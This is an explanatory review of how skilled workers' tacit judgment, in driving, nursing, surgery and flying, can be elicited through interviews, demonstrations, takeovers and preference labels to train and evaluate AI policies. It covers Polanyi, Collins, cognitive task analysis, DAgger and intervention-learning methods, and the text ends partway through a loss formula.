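# Using skilled workers' tacit judgment to train and evaluate AI for physical work

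## What tacit judgment is and how it can become data

Tacit judgment is a skilled person's ability to tell good action from bad without being able to explain fully how. Truck drivers, nurses, pilots, surgeons and crane operators depend on it for much of their working day. Engineers who build automated vehicles, robots or hospital warning systems would like to collect it to train or check these systems, but the people who have it cannot simply write it down.

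Suppose a driver supervising an automated truck on a motorway takes the wheel and brakes lightly a moment before a car from the next lane cuts in. Her only explanation afterwards is that the car "looked wrong". The truck's computer has stored the time, the speeds and positions of nearby vehicles, and her use of the wheel and pedals. The cue she used may be in this data, as the car's slight drift towards the lane marking. Or it may have been the other driver's glance at an exit sign, which no sensor on the truck picked up.

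### Knowing more than one can tell

The usual starting point is the line by the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*, that "we can know more than we can tell". *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) gives a more exact version. A person can know a thing by attending to it, or by relying on it while attending to something else. A cyclist attends to the road and relies on constant small muscular corrections. Her knowledge of those corrections is tacit to the extent that she cannot say what they are.

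The experiment closest to the truck driver's case is one by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, which Polanyi (1966) retells in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*. They flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain ones with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock at the right syllables, but when questioned they could not identify them. Another psychologist, Eriksen, disputed the result for some years but accepted it in 1960. The experimenters knew which syllables they had paired with shocks. So a person may be unable to identify a cue they use, even though someone with the right record can.

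Polanyi was less hopeful about how much records can capture. He wrote that motion studies can identify some of the movements in a skill but are always incomplete, because a learner who knows the fragments must also find the knack of coordinating them. A medical student who knows the textbook symptoms still has to learn to diagnose at the bedside. This is a strong objection to turning a recording into written rules, but a weaker one to fitting a program to whole performances without describing their parts.

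### Unspoken, bodily and communal knowledge

"Cannot tell" covers several situations, and the sociologist Harry Collins pulled them apart. Collins (2010), in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, distinguished:

- relational tacit knowledge, which people could put into words if somebody made the effort;
- somatic tacit knowledge, which lies in what a body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle;
- collective tacit knowledge, which belongs to a society, such as how to ride that bicycle in traffic.

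Relational knowledge could be put into words, but it goes unspoken for incidental reasons. *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to reviewers, mentions secrecy and people not realizing that someone else needs to be told. For example, every driver at a depot may know that cars swerve late at a certain badly signed exit, but no engineer has ever asked them. In such cases an interview may be enough, and it often costs less than a recording.

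Somatic knowledge is the best suited to recording because instruments can measure movements and forces. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle, in which the radius of the corrective turn should be proportional to the square of the speed divided by the angle of imbalance. No human uses the formula to ride, but Collins has remarked that a robot with faster reactions might, which would make that part of cycling "not quite so tacit after all". *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a cycling robot shows something about the task but nothing about how a human knows how to do it. The objection matters little to an engineer who only wants the bicycle to stay up, but it does mean that a machine that matches an expert today may be using different cues from hers, and could stop matching her when the road or the weather changes.

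Collins thinks that the first two kinds of knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot, as far as anyone can now foresee. He also insists that real skills mix all three. He says a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but cannot judge how far a finished loaf may vary and still be acceptable. The truck driver's case looks similar. She handles closing speeds with her hands and eyes, but her sense that a half-metre drift means "he's coming over" depends on how people drive on that road. A recording shows what one member of the community did on one day, and whoever uses it has to infer the convention behind it.

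*Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises Collins's later work, in which he mostly concludes that learning machines cannot infer tacit judgment. In 2018 he argued that deep learning does not acquire social understanding. In 2026 he and Thorne argued that language models cannot currently reach the judgment that scientists form by talking in small expert groups.

There is now some evidence against the view that communal standards leave nothing for a machine to learn. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, from mathematical proofs to jokes. They compared models that could use only checkable measures and written criteria with models that also trained directly on the texts and judgments. The directly trained models predicted people's preferences better in every field.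 The gap tended to be wider where more people took part in the judging (a correlation of 0.46), roughly as one would expect if communities hold standards that nobody has written out. Spangher and colleagues decline to call the gap tacit knowledge, since they have ruled out only some rival explanations. Their data also consist entirely of text and include no work with vehicles or patients.

*Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* rejects the category of collective tacit knowledge, on the ground that its defenders confuse a logical requirement with a fact about groups. On that view, researchers would have to measure how closely two drivers' habits match rather than assume it.

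### Some machine-learning terms

- A policy is the learned rule by which a machine chooses its next action from what it senses. A truck's policy might take in the gap ahead and the closing speed and put out a braking force.
- Imitation learning fits a policy to recordings of people doing the task. In its plainest form, behavioural cloning, the program learns to brake where the recorded drivers braked.
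- Reinforcement learning works by trial: the machine acts, receives a score, and shifts towards actions that score better. A simulated truck might try thousands of merges this way.
- The score is the reward. A designer might set it at minus 100 for a collision and minus 1 for a hard stop.
- A preference label is a record that a person judged one behaviour better than another, for instance that an experienced nurse preferred one of two responses to a falling blood pressure.
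- An evaluation metric is a number for comparing finished systems, such as hard stops per thousand kilometres, or the share of deteriorating patients whom an alarm caught in time.

Tacit judgment matters most for the reward. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in many real problems, writing a valid reward function is as hard as solving the problem. For example, no one can list everything that makes a lane change good. So developers often have the machine learn to estimate the reward from what people do or say, then train the policy against that estimate.

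### Four routes from judgment to data

Experts can show more in their work than they can explain. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) had a language model read expert and novice tutors' replies to pupils' mistakes in mathematics and write out the steps behind the expert replies. Novice tutors given those steps came closer to expert scores than those given the steps that expert tutors had described in interviews. Because the study was about mathematics tutoring, its result applies only by analogy to operating cranes or working on hospital wards, but it is a fair reason to study what experts do as well as asking them to explain it.

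All behaviour of this sort needs interpreting. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a common recipe: treat whatever the person did as a choice from a set of options, and work out which machine behaviour each option stands for. The person is then more likely to pick options with a higher reward r, according to

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where the sum runs over all the options and β measures how reliably the person picks the better one. Suppose two ways of overtaking have true rewards of 2 and 1. With β at 0 the expert's choice is a coin toss. With β at 1 she picks the better one 73% of the time, and with β at 3 about 95%. The learning program runs this backwards, from choices to rewards. If it has the wrong set of options or the wrong β, it will draw the wrong conclusion from perfectly good data.

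In a **demonstration**, the expert does the job while instruments record it. *Automatic construction of reactive control systems using symbolic machine learning* (Sammut, 1996) describes a flight-simulator study in which three people flew the same flight plan 30 times each. The log held about 90,000 events, each pairing a movement of the controls with altitude, airspeed, heading and similar readings. Anyone learning from such a log has to assume that the pilot flew well compared with the alternatives, and that the readings include what the pilot was responding to. Timing is also a problem, because a pilot reacts a second or more after a stimulus, or prepares before it arrives, and Sammut concedes that there is no way of knowing what the stimulus was. The researchers stored the aircraft's state from some time before each control movement and hoped the delay was about right.

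In an **intervention**, the machine does the job and a person takes control when something seems off. The log records what happened before the switch, when the switch happened and what the person did next. In a vehicle this is called a takeover. Disengagements also include cases where the system itself hands back control, so a count of them mixes human judgment with software faults. An intervention suggests that the person thought letting the machine continue was worse than stepping in, and formal models start from that comparison. But a driver may also take over because she is nervous, or because company rules require it near roadworks. When she doesn't take over, she may approve of what the machine is doing, or she may not be looking.

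An expert can watch a performance and rate it, or watch two and pick one. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) models a rating as one stretch of behaviour plus a number from a fixed range, and a comparison as a choice between two stretches. Ratings also require assuming that one surgeon's 7 means the same as another's. Comparisons avoid this assumption but can provide little information. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a person compares two robot routes that both reach the goal, so the answer doesn't show whether reaching the goal matters. With either method, the expert judges from a recording or a display, possibly late in a long session. Metz and colleagues include the judge's knowledge and exhaustion among the factors that affect feedback.

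A **behavioural trace** is evidence that experts leave while doing their ordinary work, without trying to communicate with the machine. For example, a nurse checks one patient four times in an hour and the others once, and the record system stores the times. Jeon and colleagues give a household example, in which shoes in a neat row by the door are evidence that somebody wanted them that way. Traces are plentiful and take no extra effort from the expert, but interpreting them requires the strongest assumptions. The extra visits may mean that the nurse is worried, or that the bed is next to the nurses' station, or that the ward requires hourly checks after surgery. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) describes recovering a professional's method from observation as an ill-posed problem, because many different explanations fit any finite set of observations.

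### Training a system and judging one

Developers can use the same data to train a machine or to evaluate it. They might use a thousand takeovers to retrain the truck's policy, or to test whether the new version still does the things that made drivers grab the wheel.

Rating mistakes affect training and evaluation differently. Training on many thousands of labels can average out some of the errors made by a few careless raters. A bias that raters share is more harmful, especially when the same raters supply both the training labels and the test, because the system will have learned to produce what its graders prefer.

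A demonstration is also a poor standard for grading a machine, because skilled people can do the same task in different ways. Sammut notes that one pilot may hold altitude with the throttle and another with the elevators, so the researchers built a separate autopilot from each person's flights. An open-loop test, which only compares a machine's plan with a record, would count one of these methods as wrong. In a closed-loop test, the machine's own actions change what happens next, so either method can pass if the aircraft stays level.

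### What decides the worth of a record

Three things are worth asking of any study in this field: who judged, what the sensors missed, and what outcome checked the judgment.

A domain expert has long practice in the occupation itself, while an operator supervises or steers the machine in a study. A trucker with twenty years' experience who rides along as a safety driver is both. The three people in the simulator study steered with a mouse, and Sammut mostly calls them "subjects". Data from operators can show that a learning method works, but not that it captures a trade, because the operators may have had no trade knowledge.

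A program that copies an expert's actions exactly can still perform badly if it lacks a cue the expert used. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) consider drones that film motorway traffic from above. The drones record speeds and positions, but the human drivers also react to the tail light of the car in front, which the drones cannot record. In a toy version, every quantity is 0 or 1, and a driver scores 1 when her action suits both the traffic and the light. She sees the light, so she always scores 1. The light is on half the time whatever the traffic is doing, so in the drone data her choices look random, with each equally likely. A program that reproduces this pattern exactly scores 0.5 on average, and more footage would not help. Zhang and colleagues also prove that copying matches the expert's performance when the learner has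 all the inputs she acted on and no hidden factor affects both her action and the result. Those conditions are hard to meet on a real road. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a driver who hears car horns while the dataset holds only images.

Outcomes are the check that studies most easily leave out. The scores in the tutoring study measured how useful, caring and human-sounding a reply was, but the data could not show whether a child then got the sum right. Interventions are also hard to check against outcomes, because a driver who brakes in time may prevent the crash that would have proved her right. Some judgments have no check outside the trade, so the best available way to test whether Collins's baker has made an acceptable loaf is to ask other bakers.

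## Interview studies of what experts can and cannot say

Interviewing is the oldest way of getting a trade's judgment into a machine. In the 1970s and 1980s, programmers built expert systems, which reach conclusions by applying many if-then rules. A knowledge engineer interviewed a doctor or technician, wrote down rules, ran the program on some cases, and took the program's mistakes back to the expert. In MYCIN, a system for identifying bacterial infections, one rule was roughly that if the organism is gram-positive, round and grows in chains, it is probably a streptococcus, with a certainty of 0.7.

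The interviews were the slow part, and people in the field came to call them the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. Experts tended to give the textbook version of their work, skip steps they no longer noticed, and struggle to supply numbers like that 0.7. The engineer often discovered a gap only when the program got a case wrong.

Language models have made it much easier to write the rules. *NL2CA* (2025) describes a system that turns people's plain-language accounts of their experience into formal decision rules. Its developers tried it out in driving simulations. But such a system can only work with what people tell it, so it still misses what experts can't put into words.

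### How the critical decision method works

Psychologists responded to the bottleneck with cognitive task analysis, a family of methods for finding out what an expert notices, judges and decides during a task, as well as what she visibly does. The best-known of these interview techniques is the critical decision method, which Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Donald MacGregor published in 1989. *The use of cognitive task analysis in clinical and health services research* includes 35 studies of how experts handle a clinical situation, 23 of which used this method.

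The method avoids general questions such as "how do you assess a patient?" and goes over one real event several times:

1. The interviewer asks for an incident in which the expert's own judgment made a difference.
2. The two of them build a timeline and mark each point where the expert's view of the situation changed.
3. The interviewer goes back through the timeline with probe questions. What did she see, hear or feel at this point? What did she think was happening? What else could she have done?
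4. Often there is a last pass with altered facts. Would she have acted the same way if the blood pressure had been normal? What would a newcomer have missed?

An interviewer would ask the truck driver who thought a car "looked wrong" where the car was when she first noticed it, what it did next, and what it would have had to do for her not to brake. She might then remember the car drifting towards the lane marking, or she might come up with the drift because it is the sort of thing drivers are supposed to notice.

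### What neonatal nurses could describe

Nurses in neonatal intensive care sometimes suspect an infection in a premature baby before the laboratory results arrive. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter used the critical decision method with such nurses in a 1993 study. The nurses described cues such as changes in skin colour, listlessness and more frequent pauses in breathing. More than a third of the cues they gave were missing from the medical and nursing literature of the time.

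A follow-up study, Militello's *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (1995), covered a different disease, necrotizing enterocolitis, in which part of a baby's bowel becomes infected and dies. It kills 20 to 40% of the babies who get it, and its early signs look much like those of an immature gut. Militello interviewed 19 nurses from three hospitals for up to two hours each. Fourteen had at least five years of experience in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had nominated them as experts in patient assessment. The other five had one to three years.

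Militello asked each nurse to describe a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, then one in which she had suspected it wrongly, and then one she had missed. The cases contained 117 points at which a nurse's assessment changed. For each point, coders noted the cues, the level of concern, whether the nurse suspected the disease, and what she did. Two coders independently coded 24 of the points. Their agreement was about 0.81 for both cues and concern but only 0.50 for the nurses' actions, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

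The textbooks of the time already listed the common signs. What they mostly lacked was the order in which signs appear and how to combine them. From the interviews Militello drew three rules:

- With one or two early bowel signs, such as a growing belly or traces of blood in the stool, an experienced nurse starts to suspect the disease and looks for more.
- With two or more of those signs plus signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, she usually tells a doctor or the charge nurse, so that feeding can stop.
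- With any late sign, such as a hard or discoloured abdomen, she calls the doctor at once.

A programmer could quickly put most of this into a warning system, but one of the infection signs is "look of the baby", which the interviews did not describe any further.

There are two reasons for caution. Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses. She suggests that two years may be enough to learn these strategies, but the interviews may also have collected what every nurse on such a unit learns to say, and missed whatever makes the best ones better. Her published tallies also group cues by how worried the nurse was, not by whether the baby turned out to have the disease. A growing belly came up at 29% of the points with the lowest concern and 45% of those at the next level. These figures give some indication of what nurses pay attention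 to, but they can't be used to work out how often a growing belly is a false alarm.

### How much experts leave out

The educational psychologists Richard Clark and David Feldon have long argued that practice makes a skill automatic, so that experts leave out much of it when they teach. Clark worked with surgeons at the University of Southern California to measure how much experts omit.

In the first of these studies, *Assessing the teaching of procedural skills* (2008), Sullivan, Ortega and colleagues filmed three colorectal surgeons teaching a colonoscopy, in which the doctor steers a flexible camera through the bowel. They asked the surgeons to think aloud and be as thorough as possible. Afterwards the surgeons described the procedure again from memory, and then an analyst went through the film with them in structured interviews. From the interviews, the team listed 26 steps and 16 decision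 points, and checked how many of them each surgeon had mentioned while teaching.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014) reports a similar test with three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency cut through the front of the neck to open an airway. Here the list also drew on interviews with three other surgeons.

| Share mentioned while teaching | What to do | How to do it | Decisions |
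|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopy, surgeon A | 61% | 50% | 43% |
| Colonoscopy, surgeon B | 46% | 30% | 25% |
| Colonoscopy, surgeon C | 50% | 26% | 38% |
| Cricothyrotomy, average of three | 49% | 13% | 27% |

All three colonoscopy surgeons had a reputation in their department as outstanding teachers, so poor teaching is an unlikely explanation. In the second study, surgeons gave 44% of the 46 items on the list when simply asked to describe the cricothyrotomy, and 66% when the analyst prompted them.

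Figures like these don't prove that most expertise is tacit, though people often cite them as proof. Both lists came from interviews with surgeons, so at least one surgeon managed to put each item into words. The studies measure how much one expert forgets to mention out of what a few experts can say between them. In Collins's terms, most of what is forgotten looks like relational rather than somatic knowledge. Any physical skill that no surgeon can describe isn't on the lists and doesn't count as an omission.

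The samples are also tiny. Sullivan and colleagues relied on one analyst and one hospital, found no established standard for the procedure, and acknowledge that other surgeons might have produced a different list. Still, it seems fairly safe to conclude that anyone collecting rules for a machine should interview several experts and expect even a well-prompted one to leave out about a third.

It also takes a lot of time. The colonoscopy analysis took about 30 hours, and Sullivan and colleagues cite a general rate of 30 to 35 hours of work for each hour of expertise.

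### Putting nurses' worry into words

Some hospitals let a nurse call an emergency team because she is worried, even when the patient's measurements are normal. Interview studies examine what that worry consists of, while the hospital studies address how often it is right.

Douw, Schoonhoven and colleagues (2015), in *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, reviewed 18 studies from general wards and collected 170 terms for what had made nurses worry. By merging synonyms they got down to 37 signs, which they grouped under 10 indicators:

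- changes in breathing;
- changes in circulation;
- temperature;
- impaired mentation, such as confusion or drowsiness;
- agitation;
- pain;
- no progress, or an unexpected course;
- the patient saying that they feel unwell;
- the nurse's own observation, for example that the patient "does not look right";
- knowing without a rationale.

Some of the nurses' original terms describe things a hospital computer could count, such as patients pressing the buzzer more often, setting off the bed alarm, or breathing slightly faster than the day before. But merging the terms lost detail. "Porcelain pale", "ashen gray" and "sallow" were all grouped under colour, though an experienced nurse may well use those words for different conditions.

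The last indicator includes gut feelings and knowing that something is wrong. It appears in 11 of the 18 studies, tied with the nurse's own observation as the most common of the ten. All 11 are among the 13 studies that used qualitative methods. Researchers in the other five analysed emergency calls that nurses had made out of worry, and found neither indicator. Interviews therefore capture something that call records leave out, but part of what they capture is nurses saying they can't explain why they feel something is wrong.

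Ten years later Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025), in *When Nurses Worry*, still found the concept poorly defined. They analysed 22 articles to work out what comes before worry, what it consists of and what follows from it. Their definition centres on knowing the patient, with the nurse comparing what she senses now with how this person usually is. A program that used the 37 signs as inputs would therefore need a record of how each patient usually is to interpret a sign such as "quieter than usual". Byrne and colleagues also found that support from co-workers and the organisation affects worry, so what a nurse reports may depend partly on whether she expects anyone to listen.

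### Language models as interviewers

Since the analyst's time is the main cost, several groups have tried using a language model to conduct the interviews. The results so far are mixed, and no published test seems to have involved drivers, crane operators or other people in physical trades.

AI interviewers are reasonably good at getting people to answer questions. *Can AI interview?* (2026) compares written chat interviews led by an AI with ones led by humans. On a five-point scale, the answers scored 4.9 for relevance in both groups. For specificity, which matters more for tacit judgment, answers to human interviewers scored 3.8 and answers to the AI scored 3.6. That difference could easily be chance, but the sample was too small to rule out a human advantage of half a point or more. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) recommends AI interviewers only as a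 complement to human ones, for short, focused and low-risk work.

The most impressive figure comes from an easier problem, in which everyone questioned could say what they knew. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (Zuin, Mastelini and colleagues, 2025), an AI agent questioned employees simulated by language models to reconstruct the description of a company data table. The simulation gave each employee certain facts about the table, and the agent had to find out who knew what, which is a real difficulty in large companies. The agent recovered everything in 94.9% of 864 runs.

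Su, Liu and Hu (2026), in *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You*, tested how well interviews predict people's later choices. A language model interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each, and the participants then answered 25 questions about moral and social dilemmas. A second model tried to predict their answers. It scored 40.0% with the full transcript and 39.2% with no information about the person, while always guessing the most common answer scored 40.7%. For 85% of the errors examined, an AI auditor found nothing in the transcript that distinguished the person's choice from the other options. The transcripts did help the model guess people's personality types.

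This finding applies to skilled work only by analogy, because everyday dilemmas have no correct answer and the participants weren't experts in them. It still fits the reasoning behind the critical decision method. The AI interviewer asked for concrete stories, but about ten broad psychological areas rather than the kind of decision it would later have to predict.

*KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a report by a Shanghai company and Tongji University, describes a commercial system that organises its interviews around cases. It covers 20 practitioners, including a mediator of workplace injury disputes. The platform uses their interviews and work files to record each case's context, cues, judgment, action, boundaries and outcome. An AI agent with these case records scored 89.58 on a set of professional questions, against 79.75 for an agent that searched the raw files and 70.63 for one with neither the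 records nor the files. Access to the raw files therefore accounted for almost half of the gain. The company's own platform produced the scores, and the comparison doesn't separate what the interviews contributed from what was already in the work files.

### Do experts remember their reasons or invent them?

An optimistic interpretation of these findings is that much tacit judgment is only unspoken, and the right questions bring it out. Another is that experts who can't see how they judge will make up a plausible account when pressed.

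The second reading goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know*, a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in this situation look for a cause that seems sensible, much as an outsider would.

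If that is right, agreement between experts is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten nurses who all mention skin colour may have noticed it at the bedside, or they may have learned that nurses are expected to mention it. The increase from 44% to 66% in the cricothyrotomy interviews has the same weakness, because prompts can help people guess as well as remember.

Surgeons are in a better position than the shoppers, who had no real difference to detect and never learned whether they had chosen well. Surgeons and nurses often find out what happened to a patient, and have reason to work out which signs to trust. Interviewers can also leave less room for made-up explanations by asking experts to talk while they work, which *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) says avoids the biases of reconstructing thoughts later. But the colonoscopy surgeons left out more than half of the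 decisions even while thinking aloud, so the technique seems to reduce made-up explanations more than omissions.

Researchers can also show experts a recording. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, researchers used video clips to interview nine experts about heart bypass operations and identified 137 separate mental processes, 33 of them decision points. *Adapting Cognitive Task Analysis Methods for Use in a Large Sample Simulation*, by Militello, Salwei and colleagues, describes interviews with 102 anesthesiologists straight after simulated emergencies. Researchers could use simulations like these to test the two readings directly, by removing a cue that anesthesiologists say they rely on and seeing whether their decisions change.

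Evidence from teaching partly supports the optimistic reading. In *Cognitive task analysis-based training in surgery*, all five uncontrolled studies that measured trainees' knowledge of a procedure found that it improved after training built on such interviews. *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts* attributes most of the advantage of this kind of teaching to its more specific content. But the surgical studies mostly tested knowledge through multiple-choice questions or by having trainees talk an examiner through the operation. These tests show that trainees learned what experts could put into words, but not whether their manual skill improved.

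The mathematics tutoring study by Cho and colleagues suggests that the tutors, like the surgeons, described what to do better than how to do it. Novices who used steps from interviews with four expert tutors wrote replies about as useful as those of novices whose steps came from experts' recorded replies, but theirs sounded clearly less caring. The interviewed tutors had listed encouragement as one option among many, while a language model given their colleagues' replies made it a separate step.

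On balance, interviews recover real steps and cues that experts don't mention unprompted, but none of these studies shows that the cues an expert names are the ones she based her judgment on. This may not matter much for a warning system, because a growing belly is a good input if it predicts the disease, whatever the nurse was responding to. It matters more when engineers want a machine to make the same judgment as the expert, including in cases that nobody has described.

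### What an interview can add to training data

Interviews probably help developers most by showing them what to measure. If nurses mention the buzzer, for example, engineers will know to log it. Interviews can also supply criteria for a scoring rubric, limits on what a system may do without asking a person, and test cases. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) turned interviews about recognising sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, into simulated scenarios for nursing students. Developers could test a hospital warning system on similar scenarios.

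Interviews are much worse at eliciting quantities. Militello's rules mention an increase in girth but not how many centimetres or over how many hours. *KUPAS MASTER* describes fields for an expert's thresholds, but says that the platform's own scores and cut-offs need calibrating on labelled examples. Timing is also hard to elicit. A driver can say that she brakes when a car starts to drift, but she is unlikely to know whether she does it 0.4 or 0.9 seconds later, and a truck's policy has to act at a definite moment.

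Force may be the hardest thing to learn about from an interview. One decision point on the colonoscopy list is how hard the surgeon can push without causing harm. The interviews established that surgeons make this decision, and a trainee who reads the list will at least know to think about it. To find the limit itself, researchers would have to put a force sensor on the instrument and record many procedures, including some in which the surgeon felt resistance and stopped.

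## Theory of what an intervention reveals

A recording captures the timings and forces that an expert can't put into words, but it mostly shows her work going well. Suppose a policy trained to copy a careful driver steers a truck slightly wide. The truck is now in a position the driver never got into, so the recording has no example of how to recover. The policy may then steer badly again and take the truck further off course.

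### How small errors grow

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how bad this can get. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let ε be the chance that the copy picks a different action from the expert in the situations the expert visits. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and J is the expected total cost. For behavioural cloning, the best general guarantee is

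J(copy) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

With T = 100 and ε = 0.01, the extra cost could be as high as 100, which is also the highest total cost possible over 100 steps. A policy that matches the expert 99% of the time therefore has no useful guarantee.

A machine that errs on about one step in a hundred can lose much of a run if it never gets back on course after its first mistake. On average, it spends 37 of 100 steps off course. Doubling the run to 200 steps roughly triples the loss, to 114 steps. If the machine got back on course after each bad step, it would lose only about 1 step in 100.

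Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The machine drives, and the expert states what she would have done in each situation it gets into. The developers add these answers to the earlier data, retrain the policy on everything, and repeat. The training data then include the machine's own mistakes. After enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies satisfies

J(DAgger) ≤ J(expert) + uTε + a constant

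Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If she can recover with little further cost, u is about 1, and the main extra term in the example is 1 instead of 100. If one wrong action can ruin the whole run, u can be as large as T and the advantage disappears. A truck that drifts towards a lane marking is probably in the first situation. A surgical robot that perforates the bowel is closer to the second, and relabelling does not reduce the harm done by that mistake.

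The two bounds also define ε over different situations. For DAgger, it's the error rate in the situations that come up during training, including messy ones. A simple policy may match an expert on tidy laps but do badly in messy situations, so its ε could well be higher than 0.01.

Ross and colleagues tested the idea on a kart-racing game, with a human expert steering. Recording more ordinary laps didn't help, because the laps were nearly all alike and didn't show how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about 1,000 examples each. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. This literature uses "expert" for whoever or whatever supplies the actions. The policy copied from the program often got stuck against obstacles, because the program always jumped well before reaching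 one and the recordings never showed how to get away.

### Letting the person decide when to step in

DAgger is awkward for people because a driver has to keep giving steering commands while the machine has some or all of the control, so the car doesn't respond properly to her. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, compare this to a delay in the steering, which can make people overcorrect. In their human-gated version, the machine drives until the person decides to take over. She then has full control until she hands it back, and only her actions during that time go into the training data.

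They write the rule as follows, where x is the full situation, o is what the machine's sensors pick up, and P is the set of situations the person considers safe:

- if x is in P, the machine acts on o;
- if x is not in P, the person acts on x.

Nobody has to write P down. The driver reveals it only through her willingness to leave the wheel alone, which makes it a good example of tacit judgment. The rule also allows for the possibility that she is reacting to things the machine can't sense.

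Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. Over five test layouts, HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger had one collision and left the road once, while behavioural cloning had one collision and left the road six times. They say this is too little driving to establish much.

The takeovers were also useful beyond training. The policy consisted of several neural networks, and the more they disagreed, the higher its "doubt". The average doubt at the later takeovers served as a warning threshold. In simulation, the car had about 12 times as many collisions per metre when it started in situations above the threshold as in those below it. So takeovers can help developers work out where a policy is unsafe, even if they never train it to copy the driver's steering.

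All of this depends on the person choosing when to intervene. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to judge robot behaviour, distinguishes human-gated systems from robot-gated ones, where software decides when to ask for help. Robot-gated systems save the supervisor from watching continuously, but the log then records only what she did when asked, not what would have made her uneasy.

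### Four readings of the same takeover

Take the truck driver again, over ten steps of half a second each. At step 6, a car in the next lane starts to drift, and the truck keeps its speed when it should have braked lightly. The driver notices at once but needs two steps to react. By the time she takes over at step 8, the gap has shrunk, so she brakes hard until step 10.

The log records a takeover at step 8 but does not mark step 6 as special. There are at least four ways to turn this log into training data.

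**The driver's action is the correct label.** This is the HG-DAgger reading. For each step under human control, training lowers the loss

−log π(a_h | s)

where π(a_h | s) is the probability that the policy gives to the human's action a_h in situation s. In the example, the program learns from steps 8, 9 and 10 to brake hard when a car is close and drifting. It discards steps 1 to 7, so no machine action counts as a mistake, and it learns nothing about easing off earlier.

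Shifting the labels back by two steps would not fix this, because the program would then learn to brake hard at step 6, when the gap was still large. The driver never did that and wouldn't have wanted to. Sammut describes a similar shift in flight-simulator research, made to account for pilots' delays. Such a shift works better when the right action stays the same during the delay.

**The moment of takeover is a penalty.** Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, start from the observation that people often find it easier to spot a mistake than to correct it well. A safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a crash was right to step in, but a machine shouldn't learn to drive like that. Their method therefore needs no assumption that the correction was good. It uses reinforcement learning with the reward

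r = −1 for the machine's last action before a takeover, and 0 otherwise.

In the example, the −1 goes to step 7, one step after the mistake. Reinforcement learning can partly correct this, because it also lowers the value of actions that lead to a penalty later. With a discount of 0.9 per step, the penalty counts as −0.9 at step 6, −0.81 at step 5 and about −0.53 at step 1. Many runs may show that easing off at step 6 prevents the takeover, while changes at steps 1 to 5 make no difference.

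The delay still causes some sensible actions to be penalized. In another run, the truck might ease off at step 7, when the driver's hands are already moving. She takes over anyway, and easing off gets a −1. The truck's sensors don't detect that she had already decided, so the program can't easily attribute the penalty to something earlier.

**The early actions were acceptable and the last ones were not.** Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, also use the steps where the person did nothing. They give each action a in situation s a score Q(s, a), which works as a cost, so higher is worse. With B as the limit of what the person will tolerate, the log becomes a set of inequalities:

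- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the machine's earlier actions;
- Q(s, a) > B for its last few actions before the takeover;
- Q(s, a_h) < Q(s, a′) for the person's action a_h and every alternative a′.

The program then looks for scores that break these inequalities as little as possible.

Somebody has to decide how many steps "the last few" are. If it's two, steps 6 and 7 count as bad and steps 1 to 5 as acceptable, which is correct here. If it's one, step 6 counts as acceptable and the program learns to treat the real mistake as acceptable. If it's three, step 5 is wrongly counted as bad. This reading can locate the mistake precisely after a single takeover, but only if someone knows the delay between the mistake and the takeover.

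**The driver's action is better than the machine's.** This turns the takeover into a preference label. The usual formula for such labels is the Bradley-Terry model, in which option h beats option m with probability

P(h beats m) = exp(r_h) / (exp(r_h) + exp(r_m))

where r_h and r_m are their rewards. It is the choice formula from the first section with only two options and β set to 1.

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, use a loss of the same form, but skip the rewards and work directly with the policy's probabilities:

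−log σ(β·log π(a_h | s) − β·log π(a_m | s)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

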